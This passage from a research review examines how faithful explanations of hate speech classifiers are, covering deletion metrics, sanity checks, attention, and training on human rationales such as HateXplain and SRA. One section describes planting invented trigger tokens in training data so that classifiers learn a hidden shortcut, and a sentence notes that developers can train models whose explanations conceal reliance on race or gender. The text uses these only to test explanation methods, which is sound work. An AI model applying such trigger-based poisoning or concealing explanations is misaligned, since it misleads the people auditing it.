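Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, turned the same two ideas into scores for single words and tried them on hate speech classifiers. A word's necessity is how often replacing it, alone or together with other words, changes the verdict. Its sufficiency is how often the verdict remains "hateful" when the word stays and other words change. A high sufficiency score here means the word is enough for that verdict, whereas in ERASER a low score does, so "word sufficiency" is a safer name for this measure.

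If a classifier is good, the word "women" in "I hate women" should have high necessity for its verdict, because replacing the word can leave a sentence that isn't hate speech, such as "I hate oranges". The word should also have low sufficiency, because mentioning women isn't hateful in itself.

Balkır and colleagues removed words from the posts and had a language model fill the gaps, so "I hate women" could become "I hate surprises". They trained this model only on about 130,000 harmless comments, because a model trained on all kinds of posts might have written abuse around the word "Muslims", which the classifier would have been right to flag.

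One classifier correctly flagged two nearly identical sentences, but its verdicts depended on different words. In "These women disgust me so much", replacing "disgust" changed the verdict almost every time (a necessity of 0.96). In "These Muslims disgust me so much", replacing it changed the verdict only 20% of the time, and the word "Muslims" was enough for the classifier to flag the text (a sufficiency of 1).

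The researchers trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, using either hate speech labels or broader abuse labels. They measured word sufficiency on openly hateful HateCheck sentences, then checked how many neutral or friendly mentions of the same group each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | "Women": word sufficiency | Harmless mentions flagged | "Muslims": word sufficiency | Harmless mentions flagged |
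|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

When the twelve pairs of figures are sorted by word sufficiency, the error rates also fall in order, with one small exception. The sufficiency scores came from hateful sentences and the errors from harmless ones, so the explanations predicted behaviour on sentences they weren't derived from. This is much better evidence than an explanation that looks right, because the prediction could have failed. Still, the study covers only two groups, short template sentences and a single training run per classifier.

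Low necessity predicted a different mistake, which was flagging complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both groups' names (0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims"), and it flagged 37% of these complaints. The Vidgen hate classifier, with necessity scores of 0.96 and 0.97, flagged none. The Founta classifier also flagged most insults aimed at individuals, but that is hardly an error in a classifier meant to detect any kind of abuse.

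A single attribution can't separate these faults. SHAP gave "Muslims" nearly the same average attribution in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37, although one flagged 78% of the harmless mentions and the other 22%. LIME did worse, giving "Muslims" an average of about zero in the Davidson hate classifier, which also flagged 78% of the harmless mentions.

### What can go wrong with deletion

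Deleting words sometimes leaves a normal sentence, such as "I am a man and proud", but it can also leave a fragment unlike anything in the training data, such as "Venezuelans are". If the score then falls, the cause may be the missing word or the unusual text that remains. This problem affects sufficiency tests, which keep only the rationale, more than comprehensiveness tests, which remove it, because a rationale is often just one or two words.

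Every remedy has a drawback. If BERT fills the gap, it predicts the hidden word correctly about half the time, according to work that Balkır and colleagues cite, and a word that BERT keeps restoring will seem unimportant. Their own language model avoided this, but its text became less natural as the number of gaps grew. ROAR, another approach, retrains the classifier on the shortened texts so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it, but this tests a new classifier instead of the one the explanation was about.

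The scores also depend on what replaces the deleted word. When Balkır and colleagues used BERT's placeholder for a hidden word instead of natural text, the necessity of "women" in the Founta abuse classifier fell from 0.54 to 0.19, while its word sufficiency stayed at 0.34. The broad differences between classifiers remained. It therefore seems reasonably safe to compare classifiers within one study, but not to compare a score of 0.5 in one paper with 0.3 in another.

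Muscato and colleagues compared two ways of deleting words, using about ten versions of models trained on human rationales. Hard deletion removes a word, while soft deletion shrinks the word's embedding in proportion to its attribution. If both methods measured the same thing, models that did well on one should do well on the other.

| Correlation across models | HateXplain (English) | HateBRXplain (Portuguese) |
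|---|---|---|
| Hard and soft comprehensiveness | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Hard and soft sufficiency | −0.46 | −0.21 |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, hard | −0.52 | −0.74 |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, soft | −0.67 | −0.90 |

The top two rows are worrying because models with better hard sufficiency tended, if anything, to have worse soft sufficiency. Of the ten models on HateXplain, one had the worst sufficiency with hard deletion (0.293) and the best with soft deletion (0.092).

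Muscato and colleagues describe the bottom two rows as a trade-off between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which looks like a misreading. A lower sufficiency score is better, so a negative correlation means that models with good comprehensiveness usually had good sufficiency too. However, the figures cover only ten models. They also compare different models, so they don't show whether the measures agree about two explanations of the same model.

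DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights with gradients as explanations of the same models. Gradients had better comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency on five, by at most 0.015, which is close to a tie. LIME beat both of them on both measures in six of the seven datasets. The measures seem to agree when one explanation is clearly better, and to disagree mainly when the scores are close.

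A fair comparison needs rationales of equal length. A rationale that highlights the entire post has a perfect sufficiency of 0, and its comprehensiveness is usually very high because deleting it leaves nothing. DeYoung and colleagues suggested using the average length of human rationales in each dataset, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) matches the number of words across methods before comparing them. That paper also counts changed verdicts instead of changes in confidence, which would suit an LLM moderator that returns only 1 or 0. In its version, higher sufficiency is better, so readers have to check whether high or low scores are good in each paper.

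### Three measures, three winners

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) showed that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure called infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. These conflicts therefore don't come only from noisy experiments.

Infidelity tests whether attributions predict the effect of deleting words. In its simplest form, the evaluator adds up the attributions of the deleted words, subtracts the actual fall in the score, squares the difference and averages over many deletions:

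infidelity = average of (sum of deleted words' attributions − actual fall)².

Low values are good. In "Venezuelans are vermin", occlusion gives each of the two important words 0.70 and the Shapley value gives each 0.40.

| Words deleted | Actual fall | Sum of occlusion attributions | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.80 |

If the evaluator deletes only one word at a time, infidelity is 0 for occlusion and 0.09 for the Shapley values, so occlusion does better. If the evaluator also deletes both words together, and weights the three possible deletions equally, infidelity is 0.12 for occlusion and 0.06 for the Shapley values, so the Shapley values do better. The classifier and the explanations are the same in both tests, so the ranking depends on which deletions the evaluator includes.

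Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators must justify such choices by the purpose of the explanation. A writer who wants to know which single word to remove has good reason to prefer one-word deletions, while someone asking how the whole score arose has reason to include larger ones. Their own example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must list the principal reasons. They found that this setting justified some of the choices in a bank's proposed procedure but did not settle others.

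Some tests also favour certain methods by design. One checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the post and its score for a baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods built to have this property pass automatically. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are two such methods, so a pass is no evidence that either is more faithful than other methods.

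### Scrambling the model

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the classifier has learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested explanation methods by replacing an image classifier's learned weights with random ones. The pictures from plain gradients changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed nearly the same, so these two methods couldn't have been showing what the classifier had learned. Their pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. The equivalent for hate speech would be a program that highlights every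 word on a fixed list of insults. Its highlights would often look convincing, but they would be the same for every classifier.

Input-times-gradient and Integrated Gradients produced pictures that still looked like the original object after much of the network had been randomized. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the correlation with the original signed scores dropped to zero almost immediately. A display that shades words by the size of their scores and ignores the sign could hide the same kind of change.

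The researchers also trained classifiers on shuffled labels. These classifiers memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

Failing such a test doesn't prove that an explanation method is wrong, because the test examples may be too simple. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, almost any explanation will highlight the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. "Venezuelans are vermin" similarly has only two words worth highlighting, so longer posts make a better test. Passing doesn't prove much either, because an explanation can depend on the model's weights and still describe them badly.

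Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, applied the test to text, though not to hate speech. They took the top quarter of words in each explanation and measured the overlap between models as the shared words' percentage of all the words that either explanation selected. They compared two classifiers trained in the same way from different random starting points, which made nearly the same predictions. They also compared a trained classifier with a copy whose final layers were random.

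| Method | Overlap between two trained classifiers | Overlap between trained and randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 68% | 69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Only SHAP gave clearly different explanations for a trained classifier and a randomised one. But Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers on top of the encoder, so the two models still shared most of their weights, and some of the overlap between their explanations may be legitimate.

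They also found that explanations of the randomised classifier did better than random highlighting on a deletion test, and treated this as a failure. It isn't necessarily one, because a randomised classifier still responds more to some words than to others, and a faithful method should find those words. But the result does show that a good deletion score is not evidence that the classifier has learned anything sensible.

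### The dispute about attention

Much of the argument over attention weights is about what would show that they don't explain a model's behaviour. Jain and Wallace relied on replacement weights found separately for each text. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in "Attention is not not Explanation" by asking for a stricter counterexample, a whole second model that imitates the first but has different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed how to train such models, but also found that some attention weights carry useful information about a model's behaviour.

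If a second model makes the same decisions but yields a different explanation, this disproves the first explanation only if models that make the same decisions must reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as an assumption behind much of the literature, but it is doubtful for hate speech. If a post contains two slurs, one classifier could flag it for the first and another for the second, so different explanations could both be true. The five RoBERTa classifiers that Calabrese and colleagues trained had similar F1 scores but treated neutral mentions of a group very differently. The overlap of 56% to 68% between Zafar's equivalent classifiers could also reflect real differences in reasoning rather than false explanations.

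In ERASER's results, attention matched human rationales better than gradients did on six of the seven datasets, but its comprehensiveness was worse on all seven. Its sufficiency was slightly better on five, so attention still has some value as an explanation. However, the results suggest that if a platform showed users attention weights, the highlighted words would tend to look right to people but would be less reliable at identifying the words whose removal affects the classifier's prediction.

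### Planting a shortcut to see which method finds it

All these tests lack an answer key, because nobody knows which words a real classifier relied on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created one by teaching classifiers a rule of their own. Their method works as follows:

1. Invent tokens that appear nowhere in the data, and copy some real texts with these tokens inserted at random positions.
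2. Label the copies by the tokens alone, whatever the text says, and add them to the training data, making it 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. If the first is nearly always right and the second does no better than chance, the first must be using the planted tokens.
5. Explain the first classifier's decisions with each method, and count how often the planted tokens come out on top.

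The check in step 4 worked very well. The classifiers trained on mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time, and the others were right 50% of the time.

One dataset consisted of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, in which the researchers planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token decided the label. In the second, that token decided the label only if another token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decided the label. The table gives the share of each method's top-ranked words that were planted tokens, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. For the two-token shortcuts, a share of 0.50 can mean that a method always found one token and missed the other.

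| Method | BERT: one token / two together / order | LSTM: one token / two together / order |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.59 / 0.48 / 0.60 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 versions | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |

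A method's reputation and theorems can't show whether it works on a particular classifier. For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient was nearly perfect at finding the single token that decided the output, while the mean of the same gradient usually missed it. A developer using the mean would have had to read an average of 48 words down the ranking to reach that token. For the LSTM, the L2 norm was among the worst methods and Integrated Gradients among the best.

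Integrated Gradients' results also depended heavily on the choice of baseline. It found the single token in BERT 41% of the time with the all-zero baseline its inventors recommended, and 69% with BERT's placeholder for a hidden word. LIME did well on the single token but much worse when two tokens had to appear together, a condition its additive formula can't represent.

This test is the most convincing because the right answer is known, so it is clear when a method misses it. A platform could run it on its own classifier before trusting any highlights, using a shortcut like the one it fears. The method that did best may not suit every purpose, though, because the L2 norm doesn't show whether a word pushed the classifier toward or away from a label.

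Planted shortcuts are also easier to find than natural ones because they are always decisive, whereas a word like "gay" usually affects the score together with the rest of the post. Bastings and colleagues tested only shortcuts made of words, partly because they doubted that people could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights. Their results are therefore weak evidence of whether any method would reveal a reaction to African American English. Outsiders also can't run the test on a commercial service, because it requires training a new classifier.

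A good result on a planted shortcut is also reliable only if the developer isn't hiding anything. Wang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that developers can train a model so that its explanations conceal its reliance on sensitive features such as race or gender.

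## Does training a classifier on human reasons make its own reasons sound?

Some researchers try to build good reasons into a classifier during training instead of extracting them afterwards. People mark the words that make a post hateful, and the developer trains the classifier to predict the right label and give those words the most weight. Ideally, the classifier would then flag "Venezuelans are useless" because of the insult rather than the nationality, and its highlights would show this. But a classifier can learn to highlight the right words without basing its decision on them, which makes its explanations more plausible but no more faithful.

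### How HateXplain collected its reasons

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is the collection that most of this research uses. It contains 9,055 tweets and 11,093 posts from Gab, a right-leaning social network, all found by searching for words from lists of abusive terms. The researchers ran a pilot with 621 crowdworkers and kept 253. Three of these labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named any groups it targeted, such as women, refugees or Muslims. By majority vote, 5,935 posts were hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal. The three workers all chose different labels for the other 919.

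If the majority called a post hateful or offensive, two or three people then highlighted the words that could justify that label. On average, they highlighted between five and six words of a 23-word post. Mathew and colleagues tried to give each post back to the people who had labelled it, but couldn't always do so, so some people may have been justifying a label that somebody else chose.

The data include rationales for hateful posts but not for normal ones, so nothing in them identifies the words that make a post harmless, such as the "No" in "No Venezuelan deserves to die". This is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to reduce over-flagging.

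The rationales also contain many group names. "Moslems" is among the three most common content words in the rationales for hate speech, and "white" is among the three most common in those for offensive posts. Annotators had good reason to mark these names, because they identify the target of an attack. But a classifier that learns to weight group names heavily may also do so in harmless posts.

### Scoring the overlap

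Researchers usually measure how well a model's highlights match human ones in two ways. If *M* is the set of words the model highlights and *H* is the set that people marked, intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either:

IoU = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*M* ∪ *H*|.

An IoU above 0.5 counts as a match, and the IoU F1 score combines precision and recall for these matches. Token F1 does the same for individual words. For one post, it is

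token F1 = 2|*M* ∩ *H*| / (|*M*| + |*H*|).

Suppose annotators mark "Venezuelans" and "vermin" in "Venezuelans are vermin".

| Model's highlights | IoU | Match? | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "vermin" | 0.50 | No | 0.67 |
| "Venezuelans", "are", "vermin" | 0.67 | Yes | 0.80 |
| "Venezuelans", "vermin" | 1.00 | Yes | 1.00 |

Both scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

### The best classifiers did not explain best

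Mathew and colleagues trained several classifiers with and without the rationales. To train with rationales, they averaged the annotators' marks into a target for the attention weights and penalised the classifier for departing from it. The table shows three of the classifiers, with attention as the explanation. The BiRNN is an older type of network that reads a post in both directions.

| | BiRNN, with rationales | BERT, labels only | BERT, with rationales |
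|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.698 |
| IoU F1 | 0.222 | 0.130 | 0.120 |
| Token F1 | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.411 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.281 | 0.447 | 0.424 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.039 | 0.057 | 0.160 |

The most accurate classifier in the study was BERT-HateXplain, a version of BERT trained with human rationales. Its attention matched those rationales less closely than the attention of BERT trained without them, and its sufficiency was the worst in the study. The least accurate of the three classifiers compared here had the most plausible highlights. Mathew and colleagues concluded that a platform might reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate classifier with better explanations.

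Training on rationales seemed to make BERT fairer. Subgroup AUC, which measures how well a classifier separates abusive from normal posts about the same group, rose from 0.762 to 0.807.

Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022), in *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, use the rationales differently, in a method called masked rationale prediction (MRP). They first give BERT a post and the human marks for some of its words, and train it to predict whether annotators marked the others. Given that annotators marked "Venezuelans" but not "are", for example, it predicts whether they marked "vermin". The researchers then train the same model to predict labels from the post alone.

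MRP raised subgroup AUC to 0.815, but the rationales account for only part of the gain. A control version of BERT, trained to predict hidden words instead of hidden marks, reached 0.790, about half the improvement. The rationales made a clearer difference to BPSN AUC, which is low when a model over-flags. It was 0.709 for ordinary BERT, 0.677 for the control and 0.748 with MRP.

### Did the decisions change, or only the highlights?

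One way to test this is to explain the classifier with a method that training didn't target, such as LIME, which deletes words and measures how the score changes. If training made the classifier rely more on the words people marked, LIME should highlight more of those words. The two studies contain the figures for this comparison.

| Token F1 before and after training on rationales | Attention | LIME |
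|---|---|---|
| BiRNN with an attention layer | 0.369 → 0.506 | 0.386 → 0.407 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.497 → 0.411 | 0.468 → 0.452 |
| BERT with MRP | 0.497 → 0.504 | 0.468 → 0.501 |

In the BiRNN, the overlap rose more than six times as much for attention as for LIME. This suggests that training changed the highlights much more than the decisions. MRP, which doesn't target the attention weights, produced a small gain for LIME and almost none for attention. LIME measures a classifier's reasons imperfectly, and the differences are small, but these results give no sign that any of the classifiers came to base its decisions mainly on human reasons.

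### Supervised Rational Attention

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues proposed a more direct method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. They chose one of BERT's 144 sets of attention weights and trained it to point at the words people had marked. For a post of *L* words, the penalty is

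alignment loss = (1/*L*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²,

where *a*ᵢ is the share of attention that word *i* receives, and *r*ᵢ is 1 if at least half of the annotators who gave rationales marked the word and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

total loss = classification loss + α × alignment loss.

The second term applies only to offensive or hateful posts that have a rationale. The weight α sets how much the highlights count relative to the label. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training. Eilertsen and colleagues used α = 10 for their main results.

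Suppose the three words of "Venezuelans are vermin" receive attention of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If annotators marked "Venezuelans" and "vermin", the alignment loss is (0.64 + 0.25 + 0.49)/3 = 0.46. If the attention shifts to 0.5, 0 and 0.5, the loss falls to 0.17. It can't reach zero, because the shares must add up to 1 while each of the two marked words has a target of 1. At α = 10, the shift lowers the total loss by about 2.9, so training strongly favors it.

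The classifier can get that reward without changing how it decides. The penalty constrains only one set of attention weights, and the other 143 can still carry any information that helps predict the label, including a shortcut based on the nationality. Eilertsen and colleagues also tried supervising six layers in turn, and each of the 12 sets of weights in one layer. IoU F1 stayed between 0.52 and 0.55, and classification hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. It could also mean that almost any set of weights can be trained to highlight the marked words because the decision doesn't depend much on which words that set highlights.

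### What SRA improved

The AAAI paper compares SRA with the two earlier ways of training BERT on rationales, again using attention as the explanation.

| | BERT-HateXplain | BERT with MRP | SRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 (classification) | 0.687 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| IoU F1 | 0.120 | 0.141 | 0.539 |
| Token F1 | 0.411 | 0.504 | 0.651 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.424 | 0.479 | 0.417 |
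| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.067 | −0.013 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.807 | 0.815 | 0.714 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.718 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.763 | 0.854 | 0.835 |

SRA's highlights match human ones far better than BERT-HateXplain's do, but deleting the highlighted words lowers each classifier's confidence by about the same amount. This comparison may be slightly unfair to SRA, which highlights only about 60% as many words as people do, judging by its word-level precision of 0.937 and recall of 0.579. If Eilertsen and colleagues deleted only those words, we would expect a smaller fall in confidence.

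The better sufficiency score is evidence in SRA's favour. The classifier was slightly more confident when given only the highlighted words than when given the whole post, so those words were enough for its classification. Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that the rest of the post had interfered with the classification. But a moderator sometimes needs the rest of the post to see that the user is quoting an insult or rejecting it.

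SRA's lower subgroup AUC may have a cause other than the trade-off with better highlights that Eilertsen and colleagues describe. The evidence is in their supplement, which includes results for the same BERT at different values of α.

| α | IoU F1 | Macro F1 | Subgroup AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019 | 0.671 | 0.717 |
| 0.05 | 0.397 | 0.670 | 0.714 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.683 | 0.712 |
| 100 | 0.572 | 0.694 | 0.716 |

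Eilertsen and colleagues report that subgroup AUC stayed between 0.711 and 0.722 throughout. It was already about 0.09 below the BERT-HateXplain figure when the classifier was trained without rationales (α = 0), so something else in the set-up must explain the gap. The test data may be one cause, since they made their own split of the posts. Similarly, the good BNSP AUC shouldn't be attributed to SRA, because it was already 0.817 at α = 0.

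The two papers also apparently measured overlap differently. BERT trained only on labels had an IoU F1 of 0.130 in Mathew's study but 0.019 in Eilertsen's. The claim that SRA is 4.5 times better than BERT-HateXplain is therefore less reliable than the rise from 0.019 to 0.572 within Eilertsen's study.

That rise is also the best reason for doubt, because the highlights changed almost completely while classification and fairness stayed nearly the same. Individual decisions may have changed in ways that cancel out in the averages. But the sweep has no figures for comprehensiveness or sufficiency, so it can't show whether the highlights became more faithful as they became more like human ones. Running LIME on the classifier at α = 0 and α = 100 would help answer this.

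### Three posts

In one of the paper's examples, a user praises a friend with a reclaimed form of the N-word. SRA correctly classifies the post as normal, although the slur receives 99.3% of the attention. Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that this kind of focus may help a classifier separate in-group use from abuse.

The highlight doesn't work as an explanation. The words around the slur make the post friendly, but together they receive 0.7% of the attention. A hateful post with the same slur could produce the same highlight, so a moderator couldn't tell from it why the classifier had cleared one post and flagged the other. The classifier may still have used the context, since attention on a word can also pick up information from neighbouring words. The alignment loss skips normal posts, so nothing in training taught the classifier what to highlight in a harmless one.

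A second post tells people to go back where they came from, then adds "but I don't hate all immigrants". Ordinary BERT gave most attention to "you", "go" and "back". SRA gave 84% of its attention to "hate" and "all", which annotators had treated as decisive, according to Eilertsen and colleagues, who count this as progress. But "go back" is the hostile part, and "hate all" reverses what the poster wrote. A removal notice citing "hate" and "all" would be easy to rebut, so BERT's explanation is closer to a valid ground for removal, even though it looks less human.

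The third example is better for SRA. The post, labeled hate speech, compares admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Ordinary BERT gave that label a probability of 7%, while SRA gave it 39% and put more attention on the animal comparison. Both still chose "offensive", but in this example SRA's probability for the correct label improved along with its highlights.

### What the supporters say

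Eilertsen and colleagues argue that SRA produces highlights during classification, in terms that people recognise, with no extra computation and little or no loss of accuracy. They don't claim that it settles what should count as hate speech, but they do argue that human rationales make a system's value judgements more transparent. A platform could publish the rationales it trained on, and critics could dispute them.

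Human rationales cost more to collect than labels, which makes training on them harder to extend to new languages. Classifiers trained this way could also still silence the groups they are supposed to protect.

### Whose reasons does the classifier copy?

HateXplain's annotators often disagreed about what made a post hateful. Muscato and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to SRA's α) of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for rationales, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Mathew and colleagues report 0.46 for labels.

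Estimates of how much annotators' highlighted words overlap differ more. Mathew and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.54 between annotators, compared with 0.36 for random choices of five words. The random figure is strangely high, since two random choices from a post of average length would overlap by only about 0.13. Muscato and colleagues found an overlap of 0.35 between annotators, which is below the 0.5 needed to count as a match under IoU F1.

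One post in their paper insults people who support illegal immigration and "islamic culture refugees". Two annotators called it hate speech. The third called it offensive and was the only one to mark "idiot". A majority vote on each word therefore keeps "islamic" and "immigration" but drops "idiot", the plainest insult in the post. SRA highlighted exactly the words the majority chose, so its explanation is perfect by the overlap measures, but the post's author would conclude from it that the problem was mentioning a religion and a policy.

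Muscato and colleagues also trained SRA on "soft" rationales, in which each word's target depends on how many annotators marked it. For the same post, this version also highlighted "idiot" and labeled the post "offensive". Across the English test posts, the explanations from one soft version and the majority-vote version had an average overlap of 0.42. Changing only how the annotators' marks are combined can therefore produce quite different explanations.

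Eilertsen and colleagues themselves doubt the annotators. SRA disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic. Removing those 335 posts raised SRA's macro F1 from 0.682 to 0.796. The new score is too generous, because the researchers didn't look for bad labels among the posts where SRA agreed with the label. If so many labels are doubtful, the rationales are also a doubtful standard, since they came from the same pool of crowdworkers.

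### The "random" rationales

One of the results from Muscato et al. could undermine the overlap scores altogether. When they trained SRA on what they call random rationales, its IoU F1 on HateXplain was 0.557, higher than the 0.539 for SRA trained on the majority's words. Its token F1 was slightly lower (0.635 against 0.651), and its accuracy fell from 0.696 to 0.659.

The paper says only that the tokens were "randomly sampled", not where they came from. If the researchers drew them from the whole post and then scored the model against real human rationales, a high IoU F1, including SRA's 0.539, would not show that a classifier had learned anything from human reasons.

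That seems unlikely, because arbitrary words would give the attention weights no pattern to learn. The researchers more likely sampled from the words that at least one annotator had marked, since they describe the variant as a way to capture differences between annotators. If so, the result shows only that part of a human rationale can teach a classifier about as much as the majority's version. The other variants don't settle the matter, because one uses every word that any annotator marked and another uses the entire post.

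In Portuguese, the same variant scored an IoU F1 of only 0.373, compared with 0.716 for majority rationales. Future studies should include a control that draws words from the whole post, and should state that it does. This control needs no new annotation and would show how much of an overlap score depends on human reasons.

### Portuguese

The Portuguese results come from HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Two experts labelled each comment as offensive or not and marked their reasons. They agreed much more than HateXplain's crowdworkers did, with agreement scores of 0.75 on labels and 0.62 on reasons.

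SRA worked well there by its own standard. As α rose from 0 to 100, IoU F1 rose from 0 to 0.751, while macro F1 stayed at about 0.90. But Eilertsen and colleagues also compared SRA with explanations of classifiers never trained on rationales. BERTimbau is a Portuguese version of BERT, and PTT5 is another Portuguese language model.

| Classifier and explanation | IoU F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
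|---|---|---|---|
| BERTimbau, LIME | 0.586 | 0.909 | 0.024 |
| BERTimbau, SHAP | 0.660 | 0.846 | 0.022 |
| PTT5, SHAP | 0.740 | 0.616 | 0.008 |
| BERTimbau with SRA, attention | 0.716 | 0.454 | −0.036 |

LIME and SHAP matched the experts' reasons fairly well without rationales in training. Deleting the words they highlighted also lowered BERTimbau's confidence about twice as much as deleting SRA's. The comparison is rough because the LIME and SHAP figures come from an earlier study that explained only a sample of the offensive comments. Still, a platform that wants to know which words its classifier depends on has little reason here to prefer SRA's attention, whose main advantage is speed.

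Heavy supervision may also have made the Portuguese classifier less fair. Subgroup AUC was 0.901 without rationales, rose to 0.920 at the lowest weight, then fell to 0.846 at α = 100. Eilertsen and colleagues describe fairness as relatively stable in both languages, which fits the English results much better than the Portuguese ones.

### Hindi, Telugu and mixed languages

Researchers are collecting rationales in more languages and from different kinds of annotator. *X-MuTeST* adds human rationales for Hindi and Telugu. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) trains attention on words that experts marked as morally significant in Brazilian Portuguese comments. Experts may mark words more consistently than crowdworkers do, but a word can be morally significant without being grounds for action under a platform's rules.

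*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tried four explanation methods as the training target and again found that the most plausible highlights were not the most faithful. It used HateXplain and BullySent, a set of about 6,400 posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. On HateXplain, training on attention gave the best overlap with human rationales, with a token F1 of 0.60, while training on Integrated Gradients gave 0.44. But deleting the highlighted words lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.74 with Integrated Gradients and by 0.60 with attention.

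Qureshi and colleagues conclude that training on human rationales improves both the plausibility and the faithfulness of explanations. Their table can't support this, because it has no explanation scores for the classifier trained without rationales. It shows small gains in classification, with F1 rising from 0.82 to 0.84 on HateXplain and from 0.83 to 0.85 on BullySent. The best weight for the rationales was 5 on HateXplain but only 0.05 on BullySent, so a weight that works in English may do harm elsewhere.

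Qureshi and colleagues say that BullySent, the Hinglish dataset, includes human rationales for individual words. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a preprint that reports the same scores as theirs on both datasets, says that BullySent has none. Nobody could calculate the overlap scores that both papers give for BullySent without human rationales, so those scores are best ignored until someone resolves the contradiction.

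The preprint, which calls its method HARL, looks more closely at which posts the classifiers got wrong. On HateXplain posts that mention an identity group, the classifier trained on rationales had a lower false positive rate than the ordinary one and roughly the same false negative rate. The improvement was clear for posts about Muslims, but posts about some other groups still had high false positive rates. The preprint presents these results as diagnostic, not as a guarantee of fairness. On Hinglish posts, rationale training helped most when the languages were moderately mixed. On the most heavily mixed posts, the ordinary classifier did as well or better on some measures.

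## Can explanations reveal or correct unfair flagging?

Training on human rationales teaches a classifier which words to use. A developer who worries about over-flagging usually has instead a list of words, such as "gay" and "Muslim", that shouldn't decide the classification by themselves. A high attribution for "Muslim" could reveal an unfair decision, and penalizing such attributions during training could prevent one.

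Researchers have suggested that explanations could reveal or correct unfair flagging far more often than they have tested the idea. In *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) found only a handful of papers that used explanations to study social bias in language software, and most of those illustrated a bias with a few examples. Wang and colleagues presented the first large quantitative test at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026.

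### Finding the unfair decisions

Wang and colleagues tried 16 variants of attribution methods on BERT, RoBERTa and three small language models. They used comments from the Civil Comments and Jigsaw collections that mentioned race (Black or white), gender, or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish).

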